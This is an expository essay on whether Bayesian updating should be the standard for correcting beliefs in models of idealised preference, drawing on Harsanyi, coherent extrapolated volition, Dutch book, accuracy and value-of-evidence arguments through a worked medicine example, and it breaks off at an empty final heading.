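# Bayesian updating as the standard for correcting beliefs in models of what people would want

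## What it means to correct a belief when asking what someone would want

An idealised preference is what a person would want after some specified improvement, such as better information or clearer reasoning. Welfare economists use idealised preferences to assess whether a policy leaves people better off, and moral philosophers use them to assess what is good for someone. Some AI researchers have proposed them as the goal for a very powerful machine. People want many things because of their beliefs, some of which are false or badly supported, so estimating an idealised preference requires a standard for correcting beliefs. The usual candidate is Bayesian updating, a rule from probability theory that specifies how far a piece of evidence should move a belief.

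Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond that is in either box A or box B. He guesses A and asks for that box, but the person he asks knows that the diamond is in B. Handing over box A would grant Fred's request and leave him with an empty box.

Yudkowsky describes what is wrong with giving Fred box A in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will later wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the diamond, and named A only because he guessed it was there. And he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. All four descriptions are true in this case, but in others only some of them are. Suppose Fred locks box A in a vault and dies without opening it. He is never disappointed and never regrets his choice, but he still failed to get what he wanted and would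 have chosen differently had he known. Idealised preference models are any procedures, on paper or in a machine, that estimate idealised preferences from facts about the actual person. They mostly build on the fourth description, which concerns what Fred would have chosen.

### Keeping the wants and replacing the beliefs

Fred's request comes from a want and a guess, and decision theory represents each with a number. A probability is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome, regardless of how probable she thinks it is. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability. If the diamond is worth 1 to Fred, an empty box is worth 0, and he is 90% sure the diamond is in box A, then box A has an expected utility of 0.9 and box B has 0.1. Someone who knows the diamond is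 in box B can keep Fred's utilities, correct his probabilities, and recalculate, which gives box A an expected utility of 0 and box B an expected utility of 1.

Correcting a person's beliefs means replacing her actual beliefs, inside the model, with the beliefs she should have according to some chosen standard. This only makes sense if wants and beliefs are separate enough for someone to change one and hold the other fixed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) writes beliefs as *p* and tastes as *u*, and notes that a human and an AI assisting her may decide differently even if their tastes are identical, because they believe different things.

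Ana's case is less tidy than Fred's, and the rest of the argument will refer to it often. She can take a medicine or refuse it. The medicine is either safe or harmful, and nobody can tell her for certain which.

| | If the medicine is safe | If it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Utility to Ana of taking it | 100 | 0 |
| Utility to Ana of refusing | 80 | 80 |
| Probability that a trial gives a favourable report | 0.90 | 0.15 |

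Ana puts the chance of harm at 0.30, so taking the medicine is worth 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 0 = 70 to her. Refusing is worth 80, so she refuses, and her arithmetic is correct.

Now the trial gives a favourable report, which Ana has not seen. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The prior is her degree of belief before she takes the evidence into account and the posterior is her degree of belief afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayesian updating multiplies the one by the other:

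$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Ana's prior odds of harm against safety are 3:7. A favourable report has a probability of 0.15 if the medicine is harmful and 0.90 if it is safe, so the likelihood ratio for harm is 0.15/0.90, or 1/6. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 3:42, or 1:14. The chance of harm has fallen from 30% to 1/15, a little under 7%.

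Counting cases shows why multiplication is the right step. If a thousand medicines look to Ana just like this one, and 300 are harmful and 700 safe, then favourable reports come back for 45 of the harmful ones (15% of 300) and 630 of the safe ones (90% of 700). Of the 675 medicines with a favourable report, 45, or one in fifteen, are harmful.

With the corrected belief, taking the medicine is worth 14/15 × 100, or about 93.3, while refusing is still worth 80. So according to the model, Ana would want the medicine, although she actually refuses it.

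Ana's answer changes because the correction lowers her estimate of the chance of harm from above 0.20 to below it, and taking the medicine is better than refusing whenever that chance is below 0.20. With a weaker trial, correcting her belief might not have changed her answer. If harmful medicines also got favourable reports 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 2/3 and the odds of harm would move only to 2:7. Taking the medicine would then be worth about 77.8, which is less than refusing, so her refusal would be sound under the model even though her original belief was mistaken.

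### Truth, or the best-supported belief

Fred's helper replaces a false belief with the truth, but Ana's model can only replace one probability with a better-supported one. The medicine will still harm her in one case out of fifteen. The model can't give her the truth because nobody yet knows whether this medicine is safe, which is why the trial is needed.

Discussions of idealised preference often switch between the two. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi describes a patient much like Ana. Ron has a bad case of pneumonia and prefers medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment, but A is the best and B would hardly work. His actual preference is for B, and his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the medical facts, is for A. Harsanyi stipulates those facts. Later in the paper he turns to questions about the future, where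 nobody has the facts, and asks for "reasonable probabilities" based on the best available information.

The standard for correcting Ron's belief was the truth, but here it is whatever counts as "reasonable". *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a newer proposal, leaves a similar gap. It would forbid an AI system to act in ways that increase the expected error in the factual beliefs on which a person's preferences depend. The paper suggests several ways to score the error, such as the Brier score for forecasts (the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened). But it defines error relative to "an appropriate evidential standard", which somebody still has to supply. In this report, the baseline is the standard of reasoning against which a belief counts as mistaken. In Ana's case, the baseline is Bayesian updating, together with her starting odds and the trial's error rates.

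### Where such models come from

In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Harsanyi defends what he calls preference autonomy, the principle that the final criterion of what is good for a person can only be that person's own wants. He needs a correction of this kind to reconcile that principle with the fact that people do want things that are bad for them. He therefore distinguishes manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on factual errors or careless logic, from true preferences. A person's true preferences are those "he would have if he had all the relevant factual information", reasoned with the greatest possible care, and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice. An outsider can then tell Ron that he is making a mistake while appealing only to what Ron himself wants.

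Correcting a sadist's beliefs may leave him a sadist, even if he ends up with perfect information. Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy and malice from his measure of social welfare in a separate step, on moral grounds.

Similar ideas run through a century of moral philosophy. A post that crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong traces them from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls and Harsanyi to Peter Railton in 1986. Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. Richard Brandt's account of rational desire belongs to the same family. The post also explains why later versions became more complicated. A woman who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look it up. Copying the informed self's wants would give the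 actual woman bad advice. Railton instead asks what the informed self would want her actual, uninformed self to want. Similarly, the actual Ana would do well to read the trial report, even though the corrected Ana has no use for it.

The idea also appears in AI research. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, so far as people's wishes would then agree. The example of Fred and his boxes illustrates "knew more". For "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought, without being told any new facts, would see a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The definition also has clauses about becoming more the people we wish we were and about growing up together,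 which go well beyond correcting beliefs.

A commenter under crazy88's post argues that telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless until someone specifies a good move in a form that a machine can compute or approximate. "What a well-informed person would want" has the same defect. The commenter's example is a man about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. An accurate model of him would predict that he drinks it. But if the AI can separate his values from his beliefs about the world, it can replace his beliefs with its own and rerun his decision, and the result is that he wants water.

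CEV now has as many critics as followers. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a precursor but does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. Researchers still ask the narrower question of whether to serve a want that rests on a false belief. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) discusses a man who values smoking only because he thinks it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke.

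### Who is supposed to be the Bayesian

In Yudkowsky's account of CEV, the machine uses Bayesian reasoning to estimate what people would want, but the people themselves don't have to reason that way. To explain how anyone could work out what people would think if they knew more, he describes an ideal procedure: put new knowledge into a person's mind, have her sit and think for a year, and see what her opinion is after fifty more years of growing up. Nobody can do this, so the machine has to estimate the result. He writes that the aim is to pose the machine's question so that the answer is a matter of fact, "to which simple Bayesian intelligence suffices".

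Ana shows how much turns on this. Suppose that she distrusts drug trials, and that if she read the favourable report she would lower her chance of harm only from 0.30 to 0.25. Taking the medicine would then be worth 75 and she would still refuse. A perfectly Bayesian estimator, asked what Ana would want after reading the report, should predict refusal. A model that makes Ana herself update on the trial's published error rates arrives at 93.3 and acceptance. (A Bayesian might reply that Ana is updating too, with a likelihood ratio of 7/9 in place of 1/6. In that case the disagreement is about which ratio the model should use.)

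In the bleach example, the machine gives the man its own conclusions, rather than predicting how he would respond to evidence or making him reason differently. If the machine reached those conclusions by Bayesian updating, the man in the model ends up with Bayesian beliefs without having done any updating. Harsanyi, by contrast, places the requirement on the person. He calls the Bayesian concept of rationality "a very crucial ingredient" of his theory, and his first axiom is that every individual's personal preferences satisfy its postulates. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, goes further and holds that any rational policy decision must satisfy them. But the postulates he lists in the reprinted essay are about consistency among preferences, such as being able to rank all the options. They would lead Ana to maximise expected utility, given her probabilities,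 but none of them covers how she should respond to a trial report.

Below, "a Bayesian baseline" means a standard for the beliefs inside the model of the person, as in the first calculation for Ana. Using Bayesian methods to predict an actual person is much less contentious. An anthropologist could do it for a people whose beliefs she thought entirely wrong.

### A fair referee, or one party to the dispute

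Correcting a mistaken belief about a diamond in a box is uncontroversial. Correction becomes contentious when the belief is part of a worldview, because Bayesian updating may favor some worldviews over others. Whether it is neutral between them depends on what "neutral" means, and people use the word in at least three senses that need separate names.

A standard has neutrality of justification if someone can defend it without assuming a contested worldview is true. For example, an astronomer can defend using a telescope to both a Hindu and an atheist without settling which of them is right about God.

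A method of correcting beliefs has neutrality of effect if applying it leaves no worldview worse off than the others. Carbon dating lacks neutrality of effect whenever the date it gives for a relic undermines one church's claims but not its rivals'.

A judgement is belief-neutral if it holds whichever of the disputed beliefs is correct. A clinic might offer Ana another treatment that is worth 90 to her whether or not the first medicine is harmful. The judgement that she does better with this treatment than by refusing treatment would then be belief-neutral.

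A standard can have the first kind of neutrality and lack the second. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of CEV, gives the example of two physicists, one who believes that the electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another who believes it is a million times smaller. Each would object to a machine with the other's figure built in, and a figure halfway between would suit neither. They could still agree to build in probability theory and a preference for simpler hypotheses, and let the machine work out the answer. Each would expect the answer to match his own figure, and at least one would be wrong, but he would have no complaint about the procedure. According to the Arbital page, this sort of agreement is easier to get before the machine has produced an answer.

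Yudkowsky applies the same approach to a much harder pair. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers, intelligent and honestly afraid of making a mistake, who ask what advice they would give to an atheist building the same machine. "Study the Qur'an" would not work, because the atheist would never follow it. They need advice general enough to rescue someone from errors he does not know he is making, so they settle on extrapolation, which means asking what we would all want if we knew more and thought better. They accept it because they expect that everyone will come to see the truth of Islam. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), or *Position* for short, offers a different argument for common ground. It argues that people need accurate beliefs to succeed at almost any goal, so even those who share no final ends have a reason to want them.

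Critics doubt that the common ground is sufficient. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that fundamentalists and an atheist would reason their way to one shared volition, arguing that people actually hold the detailed morality of their own culture. Yudkowsky claims less than this, since he writes that he does not know whether such programmers would find anything to fight over. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects to an earlier step, the assumption that a hypothetical, idealised state reflects people's values more truly than the messy preferences they express now. That objection applies equally to Harsanyi and CEV, and it would stand even if everyone agreed on how to weigh evidence.

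An example in Yudkowsky's own essay shows how a dispute over the baseline can arise. Fred, now a hunter-gatherer from some remote islands, hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. In the extrapolation, his wish to be free of hatred deepens over the years, even after he realises that his people's belief in celestial beings is a myth. Yudkowsky's point is about the wish, and he takes for granted, as most of his readers will, that the belief is false. But the two physicists could use a machine to settle their dispute because they already agreed about what counts as evidence concerning electrons. An islander who holds that the word of the elders outranks any observation has not agreed to that standard, and telling him that he would if he reasoned well applies it to him before he has accepted it.

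## Choosing the standard: the case for Bayesian updating and its rivals

The islander has no reason to accept a standard just because its users recommend it, so a defender of Bayesian updating needs a starting point they both accept. Philosophers have argued from a person's interest in keeping her money, having accurate beliefs, and choosing well. Writers on CEV add an argument about what rivals could agree to before they know which of them is right.

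Philosophers usually call the rule conditionalization. A person's conditional probability of harm, given a favourable report, is how probable she thinks harm is, supposing the report is favourable. For Ana it is 1/15, and conditionalization requires her to adopt that as her new probability of harm if she learns only that the report is favourable. The rule works entirely from what she already believed, including her beliefs about the trial.

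### Losing money whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. David Lewis found one that works against anyone who plans to depart from conditionalization, and Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis. Philosophers call it diachronic because the bets come at different times.

Suppose Ana accepts the published error rates but plans to lower her probability of harm only to 0.25 if the report is favourable. A bookmaker who knows her plan can proceed as follows.

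1. Before the report comes out, he pays Ana £4 for a promise of £60 if the medicine is harmful. They agree to cancel the deal, and Ana to return the £4, if the report is unfavourable. She finds the price fair, because 1/15 of £60 is £4.
2. He also sells her a ticket that pays £11 if the report is favourable. She gives that a probability of 0.675, so she finds £7.43 a fair price.
3. If the report is favourable, he sells her a promise of £60 if the medicine is harmful. She now puts the chance of harm at 0.25, so she finds £15 fair.

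After a favourable report the two £60 promises cancel out, and Ana has lost the £11 between their prices. The side bet pays her £11, but she paid £7.43 for it, so she is £7.43 down overall. After an unfavourable report the first deal is off and the side bet pays nothing, so she is also £7.43 down. If she had planned to go below 1/15, the bookmaker could have reversed the bets. He has no price difference to exploit only if she plans to move to exactly 1/15.

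The argument assumes that Ana will bet on either side at her own odds, both before and after the report. It also assumes that the bookmaker knows her plan, and that exactly one report from a list fixed in advance will arrive. In real life, Ana could refuse to bet. Defenders reply that the money only serves to reveal an inconsistency in her valuations. Before the report, she values a bet on harm, conditional on a favourable report, at £4, but she plans to value the same bet at £15 if that report arrives.

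But people sometimes have good reason to expect their later beliefs to differ from the ones they now think right. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* points out that the same technique supports the Reflection Principle, which requires people to defer now to the beliefs they expect to hold later. That principle has compelling counterexamples. If Ana expects a sedative to make her certain that every medicine is safe, she shouldn't become more confident of that now. The philosopher Ray Briggs proposed a test to separate good arguments of this type from bad ones, but the paper rejects it because it is too strict and misjudges some cases of self-doubt. Guaranteed losses are therefore weak evidence of irrationality until someone explains which ones indicate it.

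### Expecting to be more accurate

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, leave money out of it. They ask which plan for responding to evidence a person should expect to give her the most accurate beliefs, judging by the probabilities she has now. One way to measure inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between a probability and what happened, so a lower score is better. Ana can work out the score she expects from each plan:

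| Plan | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Ignore the report and stay at 0.30 | 0.210 |
| Move only to 0.25 if it is favourable, but respond correctly if it is unfavourable | 0.120 |
| Conditionalize on whichever report comes | 0.097 |

Greaves and Wallace prove that no other plan does as well. Their proof isn't limited to the Brier score, but it requires a measure of accuracy that is strictly proper, meaning that a person always expects her own probabilities to score better than any others. This requirement excludes some natural measures, such as one that uses the plain distance instead of the squared one. If Ana used that measure with a 0.30 chance of harm, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 if she stayed at 0.30 and only 0.30 if she moved to zero. She could then improve her expected accuracy by becoming certain that the medicine is safe, without any evidence. Strict propriety rules this out,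 which is a good reason to accept it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the theorem's other premises. One is that Ana maximises expected utility. Lara Buchak's alternative decision theory lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes, and Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have shown that an analogous argument then favours a different updating plan. Another premise is that Ana learns something with certainty. If she half-hears a nurse mention the report and becomes fairly confident that it was favourable, ordinary conditionalization doesn't apply. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, but one attempt to derive it from expected accuracy fails because no additive, strictly proper score yields it in that way.

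*Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) shows that changing beliefs no more than the evidence requires leads to Bayesian updating under one family of measures of change, but not under ordinary straight-line distance. A favourable report rules out cases to which Ana gave a total probability of 0.325. Minimising straight-line distance splits that probability equally between the two remaining cases, "harmful" and "safe". Her chance of harm falls from 0.30 to 0.2075, just above the 0.20 below which she would take the medicine, so she refuses it, whereas she would take it after a Bayesian update.

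Dominiak and colleagues also point out that Bayes' rule gives no answer when someone learns something she had assigned zero probability, because the calculation would divide by zero. A rule that minimises distance can still give an answer, because a closest belief still exists. A modeller who uses only Bayes' rule has to avoid feeding in evidence that the person thought impossible.

### Choosing better with free information

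In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem about looking before you leap. Ana can decide about the medicine now, or she can read the report first at no cost. If she decides now, she refuses, which is worth 80. If she reads first, there is a 0.675 chance that the report is favourable, in which case she takes the medicine and expects 93.3. There is a 0.325 chance that it is unfavourable. Her probability of harm then rises to about 78%, and she refuses, which is still worth 80. Before she opens the report, reading it is therefore worth

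$$0.675 \times 93.3 + 0.325 \times 80 = 63 + 26 = 89.$$

The general proof, laid out in Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, rests on the fact that reading first lets Ana pick the best option separately for each report, while deciding now commits her to one option for both. The paper compares this to a government that can set the best tax regime for each state separately, which must do at least as well, by its own measure, as one that has to choose a single regime for the whole country. Others saw the point before Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note.

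Good's theorem assumes that Ana will conditionalize on what she reads, so it can't show that she should. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) works through an argument from Peter M. Brown that does show this, by holding the report fixed and comparing ways of responding to it. Judging by Ana's present probabilities, if the report is favourable, no act has a higher expected utility than the one she would choose after conditionalizing. The same is true if the report is unfavourable, and adding the two cases together shows that no other updating rule has a higher expected utility. Conditionalizing is worth 89. If Ana instead plans to lower her probability only to 0.25, she will refuse the medicine whatever she reads, and the plan is worth 80. If any report would reassure her, she will always take the medicine, and the plan is worth 70.

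All of these are averages over what Ana thinks might happen. By her own figures, there is a 4.5% chance that the medicine is harmful and the report is favourable, in which case reading it will lead her to take something she would otherwise have refused. The theorem also requires that the information is free and that getting it does not change the facts she is betting on. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem fails for people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible decision theories for such people. If Ana can say only that the chance of harm is between 0.1 and 0.5, she may have no guarantee that reading the report is a good idea.

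Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of sixty directions. Looking tells you the hand's position only to within one place, so if it points to 53 you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Before you look, someone offers you two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the position is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Without looking, you should take neither. If you look when the hand is at 53, two of the three positions left open are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. If the hand is at an even position, you buy the bet on odd and lose. You know beforehand that looking will lead you to buy a losing bet, so you should refuse to look even for free.

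The trouble comes from overlapping evidence. What you would see with the hand at 53 is compatible with its being at 52, where you would have seen something slightly different, so the possible pieces of evidence aren't the mutually exclusive propositions that Good's theorem requires. Miriam Schoenfield has shown that the plan with the highest expected accuracy in such cases is to conditionalize on the fact that one received the evidence, which is more informative than the evidence itself. But anyone who could do this with the clock could work out the exact position of the hand, and Ahmed and Salow find it implausible that a glance could reveal so much. Ana avoids this problem because she can tell a favourable report from an unfavourable one. Someone whose evidence is a vague impression of a doctor's honesty, or a feeling during prayer, may be closer to the person looking at the clock.

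### Agreeing before the answer is in

The two physicists who dispute the electron's mass, whom the Arbital page calls Millikan and Nannikan, have a different reason to adopt a common method. Each expects experiments to favour his own figure, and so expects the method to bring the other round. Suppose each gives odds of 99:1 that his own figure is right and his colleague's wrong. An experiment then gives a result that is a hundred times more probable on Millikan's figure than on Nannikan's. Millikan's odds for his own figure rise to 9,900:1, while Nannikan's odds for Millikan's figure go from 1:99 to 100:99, or about even. After a second result like the first, Nannikan is about 99% sure that Millikan was right.

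The calculation works because they agree about how probable each result would be if each figure were correct. If Nannikan thought the apparatus worthless, his likelihood ratio for any result would be 1, and no number of experiments with it would move him from odds of 1:99. They must also accept starting beliefs that neither chose for his own benefit, and preferring simpler hypotheses is itself a substantive choice of prior.

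People who disagree may each expect to win under Bayesian updating, but they could expect the same under other standards. Two members of a church who disagree about a verse might each agree to let a council decide, because each expects the council to take his side. Millikan and Nannikan have a better reason for their choice. They think evidence will lead the machine to the truth, and the accuracy argument supports this view.

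The agreement also has to hold after someone has lost. Arbital suggests that people set up commitments and checks now to bind whoever builds the machine. It adds that while the outputs are unknown, Alice has little to offer third parties to persuade them that the machine should serve her extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's. That makes a common procedure an obvious point of agreement for all of them.

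The agreement gives a modeller the consent of the people whose beliefs she will correct, which expected accuracy can't give her. But it covers only those who actually consent, and the islander hasn't. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary people accept such a standard.

### From Ana's plan to somebody else's model

The arguments from betting, accuracy and free evidence all show that Ana does best, judged by her own probabilities, if she plans to conditionalize. But a modeller wants to replace her beliefs within a model, and perhaps to act on the result.

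In one case the step is easy. Suppose Ana accepts the published error rates but can't read the report herself, and a friend offers to read it and choose for her, using Ana's own utilities and probabilities. Her expected utility is 89 if she accepts and 80 if she decides without the report. By her own standards she should accept, so when the friend corrects her belief, he is doing what she would have asked for.

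Suppose the Ana who distrusts drug trials, and would stop at 0.25 after a favourable report, thinks that manufacturers hide bad results and that harmful medicines get favourable reports 70% of the time instead of 15%. She would then be conditionalizing perfectly. No bookmaker could exploit her, and no other plan would have a better expected score or a higher expected utility. Reading the report is worth exactly 80 to her, because she would refuse either way.

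A friend who uses the published rates will choose the medicine for the distrustful Ana if the report is favourable and refuse it otherwise. By Ana's figures, there is a 0.63 chance that the medicine is safe and the report favourable, which contributes 63, and a 0.16 chance that the report is unfavourable, which contributes 12.8. The total is 75.8, which is worse than the 80 she gets by refusing outright. She therefore has a reason to forbid the correction, although the same reasoning gave the trusting Ana a reason to welcome it.

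The modeller may answer that Ana's distrust is a mistaken belief, and that a better model would also give her the evidence about how honest drug trials are. That may well be right, but Ana will interpret that evidence according to what she thinks of the people who gathered it. At some point the modeller either leaves Ana with an opinion the modeller thinks is wrong or replaces it with the modeller's own. Replacing it requires a justification that none of these arguments provides, because they all take the person's starting beliefs as given.

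People who are already inconsistent raise a further difficulty. Suppose Ana gives a prior of 0.30, accepts the published error rates, and still says she would be at 0.25 after a favourable report. These three can't all stand, but there are several ways to restore consistency:

| Repair | Chance of harm after the report | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the prior and error rates, change the posterior | 1/15 | Take the medicine |
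| Keep the prior and posterior, change the likelihood ratio to 7/9 | 0.25 | Refuse |
| Keep the error rates and posterior, raise the prior to 2/3 | 0.25 | Refuse |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of the rule. On the narrow reading, a person's prior settles which plan she must have. On the wide reading, rationality only forbids combining that prior with a different plan, so she may revise either. Greaves and Wallace's result supports the narrow reading, while a later proof by Briggs and Richard Pettigrew supports the wide one. Briggs and Pettigrew show that if a prior and a plan don't fit, some other pair would be more accurate in total however the world turned out. This proof is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the person expects, but it doesn't show whether the prior or the plan is at fault.

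Dormandy (2012), in *Rationality*, defends Bayesianism but acknowledges this limit. She writes that Bayesianism describes an ideal agent who never makes mistakes. Its advice to people whose probabilities are already incoherent is to correct them at once, but it gives no guidance on which of the infinitely many ways to choose. A model of what someone would want exists to correct mistakes, so it deals with precisely these people.

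Suppose, finally, that Ana has read the report and landed at 0.25, against her own earlier plan. Refusing is still the better choice given her current beliefs, and nothing in them shows that she has gone wrong. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew argue that she should choose her new beliefs by consulting her old probabilities over the possibilities that the evidence leaves open, and this leads to conditionalization. She might ask why her old probabilities should still count. A modeller has an answer if the earlier Ana thought carefully and the later Ana was frightened or tired, but then her earlier care is what justifies the correction.

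### Other ways to correct a belief

The simplest alternative to Bayesian updating is to give the modelled person the truth as the modeller knows it. In Arbital's example, a friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is only lemonade, so you bring that, because she would ask for it if she knew what you know. You don't calculate how she would have updated her beliefs after glimpsing the shelf. People ask for help because others know things that they don't, and they want the juice itself, not evidence of it. CEV's first clause, in Arbital's summary, takes the same approach, since it refers to what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew.

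This standard works well when the modeller knows the truth. Nobody knows the truth about Ana's medicine, so "the truth as the modeller knows it" becomes the modeller's own probability. An atheist and a believer would each build a model that corrected everyone towards their own view, and each could sincerely describe it as supplying the facts. CEV's defenders avoid this, in principle, by having the machine reach its knowledge through a method that everyone accepted beforehand. The standard then depends on the argument from agreement and is open to the same objections.

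A more respectful approach is to correct people only by their own standards of reasoning. If Ana thinks a careful person checks who paid for a trial, and she forgot to check, the model can check for her. Nobody can then complain of being overruled by a standard they don't hold. Dormandy discusses a related idea from Bas van Fraassen, who endorses conditionalization but denies that rationality requires it. He thinks a purely Bayesian account leaves no room for scientific and religious conversions, in which a person changes her whole outlook. Dormandy replies that his criticism succeeds only against a restrictive form of Bayesianism. In her version, a surprising experience can itself be evidence, so a convert may be updating properly.

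Using a person's own standards works poorly when those standards rule out evidence against themselves, as some do. Under the islander's rule that the elders outrank any observation, every belief the elders teach counts as justified, including that one should trust the elders. A modeller who accepts the islander's standards will correct only his slips, such as a misremembered saying. If his standards conflict, as most people's do, she also has to decide which of them are really his.

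Open deliberation starts from the fact that people sometimes discover they were wrong without new evidence. Yudkowsky's banana-seeker needed a week's thought to see the simple plan. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family and might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Standard Bayesian theory handles such cases badly because it treats a person as if she already saw every logical consequence of her beliefs and so could learn nothing from an argument. A model built on deliberation would estimate what a person would think after hearing the best arguments from all sides.

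The result may then depend on who does the talking. Arbital discusses a man who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help him is to work out what he would ask for once he understood that his preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how one explains the problem to him, Arbital suggests falling back on a cruder method, such as asking what he would pick if he saw all three at once. That is sensible for pizza, but for a belief about God, sensitivity to the order of the speakers would be a serious defect, and there is no obvious cruder method to fall back on.

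Bayesian updating may also not be the best rule when people learn from one another. Igor Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers simulated people who tossed coins of unknown bias, updated on their own tosses, and then averaged their opinions with those of others. Groups that gave extra probability to the best explanation were more accurate over time than groups that used Bayesian updating. Pettigrew replies that averaging is a poor way to learn from other people, and that the alternative rule merely compensated for it. People who treated their neighbours' opinions as evidence and conditionalized on them would not need that compensation. The reply seems right about the ideal, but real groups may well do something closer to averaging.

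The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposes a different kind of rival, ecological rationality, which judges a simple rule of thumb by how well it suits the environment where people use it. Leonard Savage, who gave the standard theory its axioms, thought it applied to "small worlds", in which one can list every possible state and consequence. He considered it ridiculous to plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer 2024) describes how psychologists in the 1970s nevertheless came to treat consistency axioms and Bayesian updating as a universal norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces concern with limited minds to Herbert Simon, who in 1955 wanted an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power real organisms have.

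Ana might follow the rule "do what the doctor says unless a second doctor disagrees", which doesn't require her to assign any probabilities. To find out whether the rule is ecologically rational, researchers would look at how patients who follow it fare in clinics like hers. Psychologists who take this view add that there is little evidence that people are harmed by being incoherent. This weakens the argument that people should be coherent because a bookmaker could otherwise exploit them, since hardly anyone meets such a bookmaker.

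Such a rule may be better advice for Ana than Bayes' theorem, but it is less clearly a rival for use inside a model. A machine that estimates what she would want can do the arithmetic that she can't. Even if it estimates that she would want the medicine, she may have been sensible to follow her doctor instead. But Savage's restriction also applies to the machine. Ana's problem is a small world, with two hypotheses, two reports and known error rates. Nobody can list all the ways the world might be if a religion were true, or say how probable each observation would be under each of them, and more computing power doesn't obviously help.

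### Textbook rationality as a contested norm

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a related objection in *Escaping Paternalism*, which criticises economists who use psychological research to justify steering people's choices. According to a review of the book, also titled *Escaping paternalism*, the policies these economists defend are meant to improve people's lives by those people's own standards, the same claim that underlies an idealised preference model. Rizzo and Whitman reply that the textbook standard of rationality came from economists, not the people concerned, and was designed largely to keep economic models consistent and mathematically tractable. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* quotes their complaint that behavioural economists rejected this model of rationality as a description of human beings but kept it as a norm.

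Researchers still commonly treat departures from Bayesian updating as errors, the habit Rizzo and Whitman describe. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people judge how accurate an AI system was. The participants revised their beliefs at roughly half the Bayesian rate, which the researchers describe as a conservatism bias. Rizzo and Whitman would ask why this difference counts as an error by the participants.

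They propose replacing the textbook standard with "inclusive rationality", which requires only that beliefs suit the person's purposes in a particular context. They argue that supposed errors such as overconfidence, judging vivid events more probable, and rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts can each make sense for someone with ordinary aims. They also argue that it is a mistake to expect one abstract method of forming beliefs to suit every choice.

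Critics answer that under this proposal nobody can ever be called wrong, so whatever people do is best for them. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, deny this. They accept that irrationality is possible, but think it extremely difficult to find examples that are both systematic and undeniable. This helps a modeller only a little, since she would still rarely be entitled to correct a belief, and Fred would often get the empty box.

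The best reply to them uses their own test, which is whether beliefs serve a person's purposes. Measured by her own utilities, Ana's choice is worth 80 if she ignores the report and 89 if she updates on it. This argument doesn't rely on tractable models or the convenience of economists. It applies to anyone who has roughly Ana's kind of problem and wants her beliefs to guide her choice.

But beliefs can serve other purposes. A patient who overestimates her chances may find it easier to keep up an exhausting treatment, and a shared faith may hold a family together whether or not it is true. The value-of-evidence argument assumes that a belief matters only through the choices it leads to, so it doesn't apply to someone who also values the belief itself. Rizzo and Whitman are at least right that a modeller can't assume every departure from Bayes' rule makes a person worse off in some way she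 cares about. In a case like Ana's, the modeller can show that it does, provided the model uses Ana's own estimate of how far to trust the trial.

### Comparing the standards

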